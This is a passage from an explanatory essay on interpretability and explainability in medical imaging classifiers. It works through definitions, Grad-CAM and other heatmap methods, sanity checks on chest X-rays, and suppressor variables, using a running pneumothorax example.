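| 1 | 0 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | no | 0 | 1 |

If we translate 1 as "yes" and 0 as "no", classifier A agrees with her in all four rows and is completely interpretable to her. Classifier B calls every line a pneumothorax, so it disagrees with her about skin folds. Barbiero and colleagues treat interpretability as a matter of degree, so they would call B partially interpretable.

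But if the radiologist learned B's rule, she would predict all four outputs correctly while still thinking the last one was wrong. Whether B is interpretable to her therefore depends on whether h stands for her own diagnosis or her prediction of the classifier's output. Barbiero and colleagues don't distinguish the two. In their main example, the user works out for herself whether a digit is even, but they also say their definition captures the earlier one by Kim and colleagues, which was about predicting the model's output. Prediction is the better reading, because if h were the radiologist's diagnosis, a classifier that found pneumothoraces she had missed would become less interpretable to her by being more accurate.

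The translation can also be wrong. Suppose the value labelled x₁ actually responds to chest drains. Translating it as "There is a line" would be correct for every patient who had both a line and a drain, but false for a patient who still had a drain after the lung had re-expanded and the line had gone. Barbiero and colleagues call a translation sound only if the original term and its translation apply to the same objects.

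### From pixels to concepts

A table of every combination of two yes-or-no features has four rows, and each extra feature doubles the number. An image of just 10 by 10 pixels, each either black or white, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. The usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe is around 10⁸⁰, so Barbiero and colleagues are wrong to write that the image has more versions than that, but they are right that checking every version is infeasible. A computer that checked a billion images per second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all, and a chest X-ray has over a million pixels with many shades of grey. Checking a sample is feasible, but agreement on the sample wouldn't guarantee agreement on the next patient.

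The proposed solution is to check concepts, which are properties with human names, such as "visible lung edge". Ten yes-or-no concepts have only 1,024 combinations, and one check covers every X-ray with the same combination. This works only if the concepts retain the image information that matters for the diagnosis, and if the pixels affect the model's output only through the concepts. A classifier that reports ten sensible findings but also lets a chest drain affect its score independently of those findings fails the second condition.

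Concepts make it easier to check how the classifier gets from findings to a diagnosis, but not whether the findings are right. This shortcut assumes that the classifier's concepts match the radiologist's. Someone still has to establish that both detect a "visible lung edge" in the same images, and the number of possible X-rays is enormous.

Barbiero and colleagues accept that, under the definition, every function is in principle interpretable to someone, because the equation sets no limit on the user or the translation. Anyone who could memorise the complete table would satisfy the equation. More realistically, a classifier that relies entirely on chest drains is interpretable to a developer who knows this, but not to a doctor who thinks it relies on lung edges. The question "Is this classifier interpretable?" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the user and the translation.

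A more serious objection is that two systems can give identical answers for different reasons. A deep network that agreed with the radiologist on every possible X-ray would satisfy the equation even if she knew nothing about how it worked. In an appendix, Barbiero and colleagues say that full interpretability also requires the user to understand the model's parameters well enough to predict the results of changing them. This largely answers the objection but makes the definition much harder to satisfy for a network with millions of parameters.

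Post-hoc explanations add work too. If a simpler model stands in for the classifier, as in LIME, someone must check that the simpler model matches the classifier and that the user's conclusions match the simpler model.

### Adding limits on the user

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) assumes a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time, so that not everything counts as interpretable. It sets three requirements for a model to be interpretable to that user.

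Each concept must have the same meaning in the model as it does for the user. To test this, developers change an image and check whether the model's score for the concept moves in the same direction as the user's. For example, if they widen the gap between the lung and the chest wall, both scores for "size of pneumothorax" should rise. The two scores needn't change by the same amount, because people can use different scales.

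The prediction must also depend only on the concepts, so changing the image without changing any concept's value should not change the output. For example, the model fails this requirement if painting out the chest drain lowers the pneumothorax score while every concept keeps its value.

Finally, the model must combine concepts only in ways the user can follow. A rule with a thousand conditions could be precise but useless to a doctor. This requirement might exclude the 4,000-term model that Caruana and colleagues built.

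Barbiero and colleagues turn the requirements into mathematical constraints, which developers can apply in two ways. They can add a penalty to the loss whenever the model breaks a constraint, which discourages violations but doesn't prevent them, or they can design the architecture so that the model cannot break the constraint. Barbiero and colleagues claim that such models need not lose accuracy, and they report language models that matched the performance of equivalent opaque ones. Because this result comes from language models, it does little to establish the claim for medical images.

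The main advance over the 2025 definition is that a model can now fail for a particular reason, which developers can measure and try to correct. The theory still doesn't provide one definition for everyone. Its authors expect requirements to differ between users, and compare this to how different postulates produce different geometries.

### Do we need a definition?

Barbiero and colleagues quote Murphy's claim (2023) that "there is no universal, mathematical definition of interpretability, and there never will be". Their own work gives little reason to reject this claim, since they describe the 2025 definition as not universal, and whether any given classifier counts as interpretable under it depends on the user. Murphy's claim is compatible with precise definitions that suit a particular user and purpose.

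The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues in "Against Interpretability", summarised by Pedeferri (2021), that people can pursue the aims behind interpretability without the concept. A hospital worried that a classifier relies on chest drains could test it on patients who have drains and fully expanded lungs. If the worry is unfair treatment, the hospital could compare error rates between groups of patients. Neither test would require it to decide whether the classifier was interpretable. Doshi-Velez and Kim give this approach some support, observing that research on fairness and privacy flourished without needing interpretability once those fields had formalised their criteria.

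Krishnan's argument works best when people know what to test. Doshi-Velez and Kim's point about incompleteness is that people often don't know. The pneumonia team of the 1990s discovered the asthma problem by reading a rule, and might never have thought to test for it. Krishnan's supporters could reply that reading the rule helped but calling it "interpretable" added nothing. I think they would be right about the word, but hospitals would still have a reason to want models that someone can read.

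### Interpretability and explainability

Many authors also use the term explainability, but they disagree about how it relates to interpretability. Miller treats the two as the same and reserves "explanation" for the separate task of explaining a decision to someone. According to *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning*, Gilpin and colleagues consider interpretability only a part of explainability.

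Recent medical papers are no more consistent. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) separates the terms completely, using interpretability for models that are transparent by design and explainability for post-hoc methods. Lago and colleagues count both as explainability and call the built-in kind interpretability. Wang and colleagues list "interpretable", "explainable" and "transparent" as names for the same field. Physicists have another convention. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) uses interpretability for understanding a model's structure and explainability for connecting that structure to scientific knowledge. Under this convention, a developer who found a part of the network that responded to long bright tubes would have interpreted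 it, and would have explained it once she recognised the tubes as chest drains and knew why they predicted pneumothorax.

| Source | Interpretability | Explainability | A heatmap added to a black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borra and colleagues | Transparency by design | Post-hoc methods | Explainability |
| Lago and colleagues | The built-in form of explainability | Built-in and post-hoc methods | Explainability |
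| Wang and colleagues | All five elements, by any method | Another name for the same field | Interpretability |
| Gambhir and colleagues | Understanding the model's structure | Connecting it to scientific knowledge | Either, depending on its use |

A manufacturer could therefore advertise the same heatmap as a form of interpretability or as a substitute for it, and cite a published paper to support either claim.

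### Which disagreements are only about words?

Borra et al. and Wang et al. could agree on every fact about the pneumothorax classifier and still disagree about whether its heatmap makes it more interpretable, because they would be disagreeing about what "interpretable" means. They could settle this by dropping the word and describing the heatmap as a post-hoc explanation that shows a location. Most disputes about the boundary between interpretability and explainability are also about the meanings of words, and could be settled the same way.

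Another dispute is about facts, so defining terms cannot settle it. Borra and colleagues see a fundamental trade-off between performance and transparency, while *The Standard Interpretable Model* attributes the trade-off to poor design. To settle this, developers would have to build transparent and opaque classifiers for the same medical task and compare them.

The remaining disagreements are about aims. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical machine learning is a problem insofar as it threatens two purposes: making models that work on new patients, and helping clinicians and machines make good decisions together. These purposes call for different kinds of understanding. A developer who wants the pneumothorax classifier to work in the emergency department needs to know whether it relies on drains, so Miller's definition, which emphasizes causes, suits her. A radiologist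 deciding when to overrule the classifier may need only to predict when it will be wrong, which is closer to Kim and colleagues' definition. She could learn from experience that it raises false alarms in patients with drains, and overrule it correctly, without knowing what happens inside the network.

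## What does a heatmap on a medical image show?

Heatmaps are the most common kind of explanation in medical imaging. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) notes that many large vendors of chest X-ray software use them to show where a finding is. A radiologist who sees a red patch over the top of the left lung will probably assume that the classifier found something there. Whether she is right depends partly on how the program calculated the heatmap, which can be done in several quite different ways.

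### Gradient maps

The simplest method is the one Lipton described, which uses the gradient (rate of change) of the score S with respect to each pixel of the image x:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

Training a network already requires derivatives of this kind, so the map takes little computation. A colour image, such as a skin photograph, has three values per pixel and therefore three gradients. According to *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, programs typically keep the largest. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques* points out that these maps don't distinguish pixels that support a diagnosis from pixels that contradict it.

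A gradient measures how sensitive a model's output is to an input feature, which is different from how much that feature contributed to the output. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) gives the example of a linear model, S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose gradient is (w₁, w₂) for every input. If x₁ were the brightness of the lung edge, the map would give it the same importance whether the edge was bright or absent.

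A gradient-based heatmap can also miss a feature that determined the score. Suppose the score rises with the brightness of an edge until the brightness reaches 1, and then stays flat. At a brightness of 2, the gradient is zero, even though the edge produced the entire score. Researchers call this gradient saturation.

Gradient maps are fragile, as Lipton warned, and they tend to look speckled. SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by averaging the maps for many noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation produces crisp outlines by setting negative gradients to zero as it works backwards through the network.

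### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, used the feature maps of the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. They expected this layer to offer the best compromise, because it responds to meaningful structures but still keeps their rough positions. The program first gives each feature map a weight:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Here y is the network's total for the condition, before the final function turns it into a score. Aₖ(i, j) is the value in row i and column j of feature map k, and Z is the number of positions in the map. The weight is therefore the average gradient over the whole feature map. The program then multiplies each map by its weight, adds the results and sets negative values to zero, a step called ReLU:

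L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

Suppose the last layer of the pneumothorax classifier has only two feature maps, each 2 by 2. One responds to a lung edge and has a weight of 0.5. The other responds to lung markings that reach the chest wall, which are evidence against a pneumothorax, and has a weight of −0.25.

| Position | Lung-edge map | Markings map | Weighted sum | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
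| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | −0.5 | 0 |

The heatmap has one bright corner and doesn't show the evidence against the diagnosis. In many networks, the last step averages each feature map and adds up the averages with fixed weights. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) explain in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* that the weighted sums in such a network add up to y minus a constant. If the constant is zero, y is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, and the sigmoid function gives a score of 0.73. If the markings map had 8s instead of 2s, y would be 2 − 2 − 2 = −2 and the score would be 0.12, but the radiologist would see the same heatmap.

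Selvaraju and colleagues discarded negative values in Grad-CAM because these probably belong to other objects, and because maps that kept them were worse at locating objects. Discarding them makes sense for a photograph of a dog and a cat, where the evidence against "dog" is often the cat, but less sense for an X-ray, where a radiologist who suspects a skin fold might well want to see them.

Grad-CAM heatmaps are blurred because the last layer is coarse. Its feature maps measured 14 by 14 in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used. Saporta and colleagues describe stretching maps of this size over X-rays of about 2,000 by 2,000 pixels, so each value covers a square roughly 143 pixels wide. If the X-ray shows 40 centimetres of the patient, that is nearly three centimetres, wider than many pneumothoraces. Interpolating between these values makes the heatmap look smooth but adds no information.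 Each value also depends on a large area of the image, so the feature responsible may lie outside its square.

Earlier layers have finer maps, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM was worse at telling classes apart with those layers. They instead proposed Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the blurred heatmap by the sharp outlines from guided backpropagation.

### Integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP

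Integrated gradients deals with saturation by starting from a baseline image x̄, often completely black, and changing it gradually into the X-ray. The program averages the gradients along the way and multiplies the average by the difference between the two images:

E(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

For the saturated lung edge above, the gradient is 1 during the first half of the change and 0 during the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the brightness of 2 gives 1, which is the entire score. But the scores depend on the baseline. If the baseline is black, a black pixel gets an importance of zero, because x − x̄ is zero, even if the network relies on that pixel. Air looks black on an X-ray, so the heatmap can miss the dark space outside a collapsed lung.

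LIME works by running the classifier many times and does not need its gradients. Chapagai and colleagues ran the classifier on 1,000 versions of each X-ray with different patches blacked out, then fitted a simple linear model to the results. They used each patch's weight in the linear model as its importance. X-rays with blacked-out patches look like nothing in the training set, so the classifier may respond to the patches themselves as well as to the missing anatomy.

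SHAP estimates Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Suppose the score is 0.1 with neither the drain nor the lung edge visible, 0.7 with only the drain, 0.5 with only the edge and 0.9 with both. Adding the drain first raises the score by 0.6, and adding it second raises it by 0.4, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.5. The edge gets 0.3 by the same method. Together they account for the whole rise of 0.8. An image with 20 patches has over a million combinations, so programs have to estimate the values. Chapagai and colleagues used 50 other X-rays as baselines and 100 samples per explanation, and they still found that SHAP and LIME required too much computation to run on the whole dataset.

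Researchers have tested heatmap methods by asking whether a heatmap depends on the trained model, whether it covers the lesion, and whether it shows what the model used, but they often treat these as one question. For example, *Saliency-Bench*, a collection of tests for heatmap methods, is meant to measure how well a method highlights the regions that influence a prediction, "aligning the model's rationale with human reasoning". If the classifier relies on a chest drain instead of the lesion, a heatmap that correctly highlights the drain will not match human reasoning.

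### Does the heatmap depend on the trained model?

Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working back to the first, and compared the heatmaps at each stage. Randomising the weights destroys what the network learned, so a heatmap that stays the same can't be showing it. They also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels in the training set but did no better than chance on new images.

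Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed when the weights were random. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training. A heatmap can therefore look convincing without containing any information about the classifier. An edge detector applied to a chest X-ray, for example, would trace the ribs, the heart and the edge of a collapsed lung.

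With integrated gradients, a bird in a photograph was still visible in the map after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, because the method multiplies the gradients by the image. But the signs of the values were no longer related to the original ones. Someone who saw only their magnitudes could easily have mistaken the map for a genuine explanation.

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) repeated the weight test on chest X-rays. They trained one classifier to detect pneumothorax and another to detect pneumonia, and tried eight heatmap methods. A method passed if its maps before and after randomising all the weights differed at least as much as maps of two randomly chosen X-rays usually did. Five methods failed for pneumothorax and two for pneumonia.

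| Method | Adebayo and colleagues, photographs and simple images | Arun and colleagues, pneumothorax | Arun and colleagues, pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Integrated gradients | Mixed | Fail | Fail |
| Grad-CAM | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Only Grad-CAM has a consistent record. The two studies used different images and different standards for passing, which may explain why guided backpropagation failed one and passed the other. Chest X-rays all look fairly similar, so the maps of two patients may be similar too, which would make Arun and colleagues' standard easier to meet. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that results also depend on the task. On tasks designed to remove this dependence, plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed.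 *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that left the gradients unmodified, including a version of SHAP, responded to random weights.

More recent studies have applied the test to vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and calculate how the patches relate to each other. Chapagai and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a transformer on chest X-rays, then randomised only the final layer of each. The rank correlation between the old and new Grad-CAM maps was 0.030 for the convolutional network and −0.125 for the transformer, so both passed easily.

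Failing the randomisation test is good evidence against a heatmap method, but passing it shows only that the map depends in some way on the model's weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that randomisation changed the maps of a new transformer, and concludes that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". This doesn't follow, because a method that always highlighted the wrong region would also pass if random weights made it highlight a different one.

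### Does the heatmap cover the lesion?

Researchers study what a heatmap shows by comparing it with outlines drawn by radiologists. Arun and colleagues treated each pixel's importance as a prediction that the pixel was inside the outline, and calculated the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that are inside the outline, and recall is the share of the outline that the map highlights.

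For pneumothorax, the best method was XRAI, which builds on integrated gradients but highlights whole regions. It scored 0.224, and the worst method scored 0.024. A U-Net, a network trained to reproduce radiologists' outlines, scored 0.404. The comparison is a little unfair because the classifiers were not trained on outlines. But Arun and colleagues also averaged all the outlines from the training and validation sets and used this average as the heatmap for every patient. It scored 0.142, as good as or better than most of the heatmap methods, although it contained no information about the individual patient. For pneumonia, it scored 0.465 and beat every method except XRAI, which scored 0.519.

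XRAI also failed the weight test on both datasets, so the method that best covered the lesion was one of the least dependent on what the classifier had learned. A hospital that chose its heatmaps by how well they matched radiologists' outlines would have picked XRAI.

Arun and colleagues also trained the same design of network twice and compared the resulting heatmaps. On a similarity scale where identical images score 1, the best method scored 0.643 for pneumothorax and the worst 0.176, while two separately trained U-Nets scored 0.976. A radiologist would worry if heatmaps changed this much after a software update. The inconsistency doesn't prove the maps were wrong, though, because two networks can reach the same diagnosis from different features.

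Saporta and colleagues compared heatmaps with radiologists' own outlines of findings on X-rays from Stanford. Two radiologists drew reference outlines for ten kinds of finding, and three others outlined the findings again to provide a human benchmark. Of the seven heatmap methods tested, Grad-CAM generally did best. Its overlap with the reference outlines, measured as the shared area divided by the total area covered, was on average 26.6% worse than the benchmark radiologists'. Its hit rate, which is how often the brightest pixel falls inside the reference outline, was 29.4% worse.

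The results behind these averages varied widely by finding. Grad-CAM's overlap was 76.2% worse than the radiologists' for lung lesions but 56.1% better for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung. It did worst on findings that were small, long or irregular in shape, as expected with a 14 by 14 grid. One of the analyses had only 11 positive predictions of pneumothorax, so the study provides little evidence about that condition. The radiologists also disagreed with one another. Even for an enlarged heart, the finding on which they agreed most, their average overlap was only 0.720.

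The result for support devices, such as tubes and wires, is the most worrying for anyone hoping a heatmap will reveal a classifier's reliance on chest drains. The classifier detected these devices with an AUC of 0.969, but Grad-CAM's hit rate was only 0.357, compared with over 0.9 for the radiologists. If Grad-CAM usually misses these devices even when the classifier is trained to detect them, a radiologist shouldn't be reassured when it fails to highlight a drain on a pneumothorax alert.

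Newer networks have not solved the problem. Chapagai and colleagues tested their two classifiers on X-rays from the training hospital, from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. On 520 findings from Stanford, Grad-CAM's hit rate was 0.575 for the convolutional network and 0.381 for the transformer, against 0.888 for radiologists. At the training hospital, the brightest pixel in the transformer's heatmap never fell on a pneumothorax. Yet the two classifiers were almost equally accurate on that hospital's X-rays, with average AUCs of 0.847 and 0.837.

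Part of the explanation may be that Grad-CAM works poorly on transformers. For the transformer, LIME and SHAP agreed fairly well on how much importance fell inside the chest (correlations of 0.508 to 0.615), but Grad-CAM agreed with neither. This evidence is only suggestive, because LIME and SHAP could both be wrong in the same way. Chapagai and colleagues didn't try methods designed for transformers.

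*Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* used such a method. Its model is built on DINOv2, a general-purpose image model. The heatmaps come from the transformer's attention values, which control how much each part of the input affects the others. For comparison, the researchers applied Grad-CAM to a 3D convolutional network. A radiologist who didn't know which model had produced each map found that only 37 of 150 Grad-CAM maps highlighted the right slice of the scan, and none highlighted the core of the lesion. The paper reports that the attention maps did better. But the two systems used different models as well as different heatmap methods, so the comparison can't show which difference was responsible.

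Heatmaps could still help warn of errors if maps in the right place usually accompanied correct predictions. Chapagai and colleagues tested this with a measure called anatomical enrichment. It is the share of a map's importance that falls inside the chest, divided by the share of the image that the chest occupies. A value of 1 means that importance is no more concentrated in the chest than in the rest of the image. They measured how well enrichment separated correct alerts from false ones. At the training hospital, the AUC was 0.484 for the convolutional network and 0.524 for the transformer, both close to guessing. The distance between the model's score and the threshold separated them better, with AUCs of 0.646 and 0.660 respectively.

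In Hanoi, enrichment became somewhat informative for the convolutional network, with an AUC of 0.618, but the distance from the threshold was still more informative, with an AUC of 0.685. A warning system that combined both measures using rules learned at the training hospital did worse in Hanoi than one that ignored the heatmaps. Alerts with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong at the training hospital, but more likely to be right in Hanoi. Enrichment is a crude measure, since a map of the wrong part of the chest counts as a good one, so a finer measure might work better. But the finding fits how Grad-CAM works, because a confident false alarm comes from strong evidence somewhere in the chest, just as a correct alert does.

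### Does the heatmap show what the model used?

For networks that average their last feature maps, the Grad-CAM map accounts exactly for all of y except a constant, before the program removes the negative values. The map therefore correctly shows where the last layer registered the evidence. But it doesn't identify the feature, because a bright square near the top of the lung could come from the lung edge, the tip of a drain or both. It also adds little to what the score shows about the strength of the evidence. Chapagai and colleagues describe the map as a spatial rearrangement of the score and not an independent check on it.

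Researchers can test a heatmap more directly by changing the image and running the classifier again. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* describes a test that shows the classifier only the part of a chest X-ray that a heatmap ranks as most important, enlarges that part step by step, and records the output each time. A good ranking should restore the prediction quickly. Guided integrated gradients scored best, at 0.735. Grad-CAM scored 0.594, worse than the 0.683 for pixels chosen at random.

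The paper urges caution about this test because the methods that scored badly produced more focused and understandable heatmaps. That is a weak reason, since an understandable heatmap can be unfaithful. A better reason is that the test uses images unlike those the classifier was trained on. Random pixels scattered across an X-ray may give the classifier a rough picture of the whole chest, while the top-ranked pixels of a Grad-CAM map form a single blob. Random selection might then score better even if Grad-CAM had identified the right region.

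### Is the map wrong, or the model?

A heatmap that misses the lesion may still correctly show what the classifier used. If the classifier relies on a chest tube, a faithful map should highlight the tube, but every comparison with a radiologist's outline of the lesion will count this as an error. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that much of a chest tube may lie outside the outlined region. Saporta and colleagues explain that poor overlap could come from a good heatmap method applied to a bad model, a bad method applied to a good model, or a failure of both. They conclude that their own results can't distinguish between these explanations.

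This is a strong defence of heatmaps against the localisation studies, but it also implies that overlap can't prove a map either faithful or unfaithful. A manufacturer that uses the argument to excuse maps with poor overlap therefore can't cite good overlap as evidence that its other maps are faithful.

To separate the two explanations, researchers need to know what the model uses before they look at the heatmap. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* does this with images that each contain two objects, such as a shape and a digit. The researchers trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit, then applied the same heatmap methods to both. For the same image, a correct map had to highlight the shape for the first network and the digit for the second. The methods tested generally produced correct maps.

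The same design would work for X-rays. Researchers could add an artificial drain to some images and train two classifiers. In the first classifier's training data, the drain would always match the label and the lung edge would appear equally often with either label. In the second's, the roles would be reversed. The researchers would check that each classifier had learned the intended feature by removing the drain or the lung edge and seeing whether the score changed. Then they would produce heatmaps of X-rays that showed both features. A method would pass if it highlighted the drain for the first classifier and the lung edge for the second, which is a much harder test than randomising the weights. If it highlighted the lung edge for both, it would be wrong about the first classifier, even if radiologists liked its maps.

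Researchers can't choose what a classifier already in use has learned, but they can still test its heatmaps by editing the images. Suppose the heatmap misses a pneumothorax, and replacing the collapsed lung with a realistic picture of a normal one lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.1. The heatmap is wrong, because the classifier was using the pneumothorax. If the score instead stays at 0.9 after that edit but falls when the researchers remove the chest drain, the classifier is at fault for relying on the drain, and a heatmap that highlighted the drain was right. The researchers would also need to make an edit of the same size in an irrelevant part of the image, to check whether the editing itself changes the score.

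## What would make an explanation correct?

If editing an X-ray shows that a classifier's score depends on a chest drain, a heatmap that misses the drain has failed to show what the classifier used. But the inventors of heatmap methods rarely say that their maps should show what the classifier used. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that popular explanation methods have no stated problem to solve. Researchers design an algorithm first and then demonstrate it on examples they have chosen, so the algorithm defines the thing it is supposed to measure. The inventors of LIME, for instance, didn't define which features it should highlight, so there is no correct answer to check a LIME heatmap against, as there is for a classifier's diagnosis when the X-ray has a label.

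Some researchers have proposed axioms for explanations. One axiom requires a score of zero for any feature that has no mathematical effect on the network's output. Haufe and colleagues accept such axioms as sanity checks, but a method can satisfy them and still be unfit for its purpose. People usually want explanations in order to check and correct models, make scientific discoveries, or find out what to change to get a better outcome. According to Haufe and colleagues, a method can't reliably serve any of these purposes unless it has the statistical association property:

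if the method marks feature xⱼ as important, then xⱼ is statistically associated with the target y

The target is whatever the label records, such as whether the patient has a pneumothorax. A feature is associated with the target if knowing the feature changes the probability of, in this example, a pneumothorax. The property requires every feature a method highlights to be associated with the target, but the method doesn't have to highlight every associated feature. It should leave out an associated feature that the classifier ignores.

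### A useful feature with no information about the disease

A feature can improve a classifier's predictions without being associated with the target. Statisticians call this a suppressor variable. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse an example with two features:

x₁ = y + η₁

x₂ = η₂

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The noise terms η₁ and η₂ are normally distributed and correlated with each other. In a hypothetical X-ray version, y = +1 means a pneumothorax, x₁ is the brightness where a lung edge would appear, and x₂ is the brightness of the empty background beside the patient. X-ray exposure affects both brightness values. If exposure varies in the same way for patients with and without a pneumothorax, the background contains no information about the disease, and a classifier given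 only the background would do no better than chance.

The background is still useful, because it shows how much of the brightness at the lung edge comes from the exposure. The best linear classifier predicts a pneumothorax when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above zero, with these weights:

w₁ = α and w₂ = −αcs₁/s₂, where α = 1/√(1 + (cs₁/s₂)²)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise, and c is the correlation. With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, which are among the values in the paper, cs₁/s₂ = 0.8 × 0.894/0.707 = 1.012. This makes w₁ 0.703 and w₂ −0.711, so the uninformative background gets a weight slightly larger in magnitude.

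The paper gives the formula but not these two weights or the resulting accuracies, which follow from the normal distribution. With x₁ alone, the noise outweighs the label in 13.2% of patients, so accuracy is 86.8%. Using the background to correct for exposure cuts the noise variance from 0.8 to 0.288 and raises accuracy to 96.9%.

### What explanation methods do with the background

Suppose a patient has a pneumothorax but the X-ray came out dark, so that x₁ = −0.2 and x₂ = −1. A classifier that uses only x₁ would miss it. The classifier that uses both features computes 0.703 × (−0.2) + (−0.711) × (−1) = 0.57 and diagnoses it correctly. The table applies the formulas of Wilming and colleagues to this patient.

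| Method | Lung edge (x₁) | Background (x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| SHAP, treating the features as independent | −0.14 | 0.71 |
| SHAP, allowing for their correlation | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Pattern | above 0 | 0 |

The usual version of SHAP treats the features as independent, counts the lung edge as evidence against a pneumothorax, and credits the whole diagnosis to the background. Allowing for the correlation helps, but the background still gets the higher score. *cc-Shapley* (2026) relates this to collider bias, an association that appears between two unrelated causes once their common effect is known. The disease and the exposure both affect brightness at the lung edge. A reading of −0.2 there is weak evidence against a pneumothorax on its own, but good evidence for one on an X-ray this dark.

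Pattern gets the intended answer because it uses the training data as well as the weights. It calculates the covariance between each feature and the classifier's output. The background has a covariance of 0.506 with the lung edge and a variance of 0.5, so its covariance with the output is 0.703 × 0.506 − 0.711 × 0.5 = 0.

Haufe and colleagues list the methods that give importance to suppressors in analyses like this one:

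- plain gradients and integrated gradients
- LIME
- Shapley values and both versions of SHAP
- layer-wise relevance propagation and deep Taylor decomposition, which pass the score backwards through a network
- counterfactual explanations
- permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values among patients and measures the loss of performance
- partial dependence plots, which show the average output for each value of a feature
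- pixel flipping, a common test of faithfulness that removes features and measures the damage

For Shapley values, the result can depend on how the researcher defines the contribution of a group of features. Grad-CAM is not on the list, and this example can't test it, because a linear model with two inputs has no feature maps.

The problem also appears in images. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) generated images of 8 by 8 pixels. The class affected the upper left and lower left corners, while a strong source of noise affected the upper left and upper right. The upper right corner therefore contained no information about the class, but a classifier could use it to remove noise from the upper left. LIME, SHAP, layer-wise relevance propagation and several other methods gave the upper right corner substantial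 importance. Permutation importance and relevance propagation ranked it above the lower left corner, which had a clean signal. Even with a strong signal, LIME's averaged maps separated informative from uninformative pixels with an AUC of only about 0.6, while Pattern came close to 1.

### Simple models have the same problem

The classifier in the two-feature example is simple enough to work through by hand, so it has Lipton's simulatability, and its two inputs have plain meanings. Yet a doctor who read the weights 0.703 and −0.711 might conclude that a dark background is a sign of pneumothorax. The same weights would be right if the two features were independent signs of disease, and nothing in them shows that one feature is there to cancel noise. The doctor would need to know how exposure affects X-rays to find that out.

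Haufe and colleagues report the same difficulty with generalized additive models, which include the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues. Using fewer features leaves fewer to investigate, but any that remain could still be suppressors. They therefore consider it misleading to speak of a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, since the simple model isn't clearly interpretable either. This goes too far as an argument against simple models, because the pneumonia team discovered the asthma pattern through a readable model.

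### Shouldn't an explanation show what the classifier depends on?

The classifier depends on the background, so it seems odd to criticise an explanation for showing this. Shuffling the background values among the patients would reduce the accuracy from 96.9% to 80.9%, lower than if the classifier had never used the background. An explanation that gave the background a score of zero would hide this dependence.

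*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the right kind of Shapley value depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to change a model's prediction needs to know what the model responds to, while a biologist looking for genes related to a disease is more interested in the data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) separates two questions. The first is how the prediction would change if someone forced a feature to its baseline value, which suits debugging. The second is how the expected prediction changes when someone learns the feature's value, which suits the study of predictive importance. The answers are guaranteed to agree only if the features are independent, which neighbouring parts of an X-ray are not.

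Haufe and colleagues reply that knowing what the model responds to doesn't give people what they want from explanations. A radiologist who sees a bright patch outside the patient's body will probably conclude that the classifier relies on an irrelevant cue, and may reject a classifier that correctly adjusts for exposure. The same mistake could affect decisions about fairness. Wilming and colleagues describe a disease marker whose normal level differs between men and women, though the disease is equally common in both. A good classifier adjusts for sex, but a high importance score for sex could make a doctor think that sex affects the risk of disease.

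They also question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. In a second example, x₁ = y − x₂, so adding the two features recovers the label exactly. If the exposure changed before the X-ray was taken, x₁ and x₂ would change together and the output would stay the same, but if someone edited only the background of the finished image, the output would change. The classifier therefore depends on the background in the second sense but not in the first.

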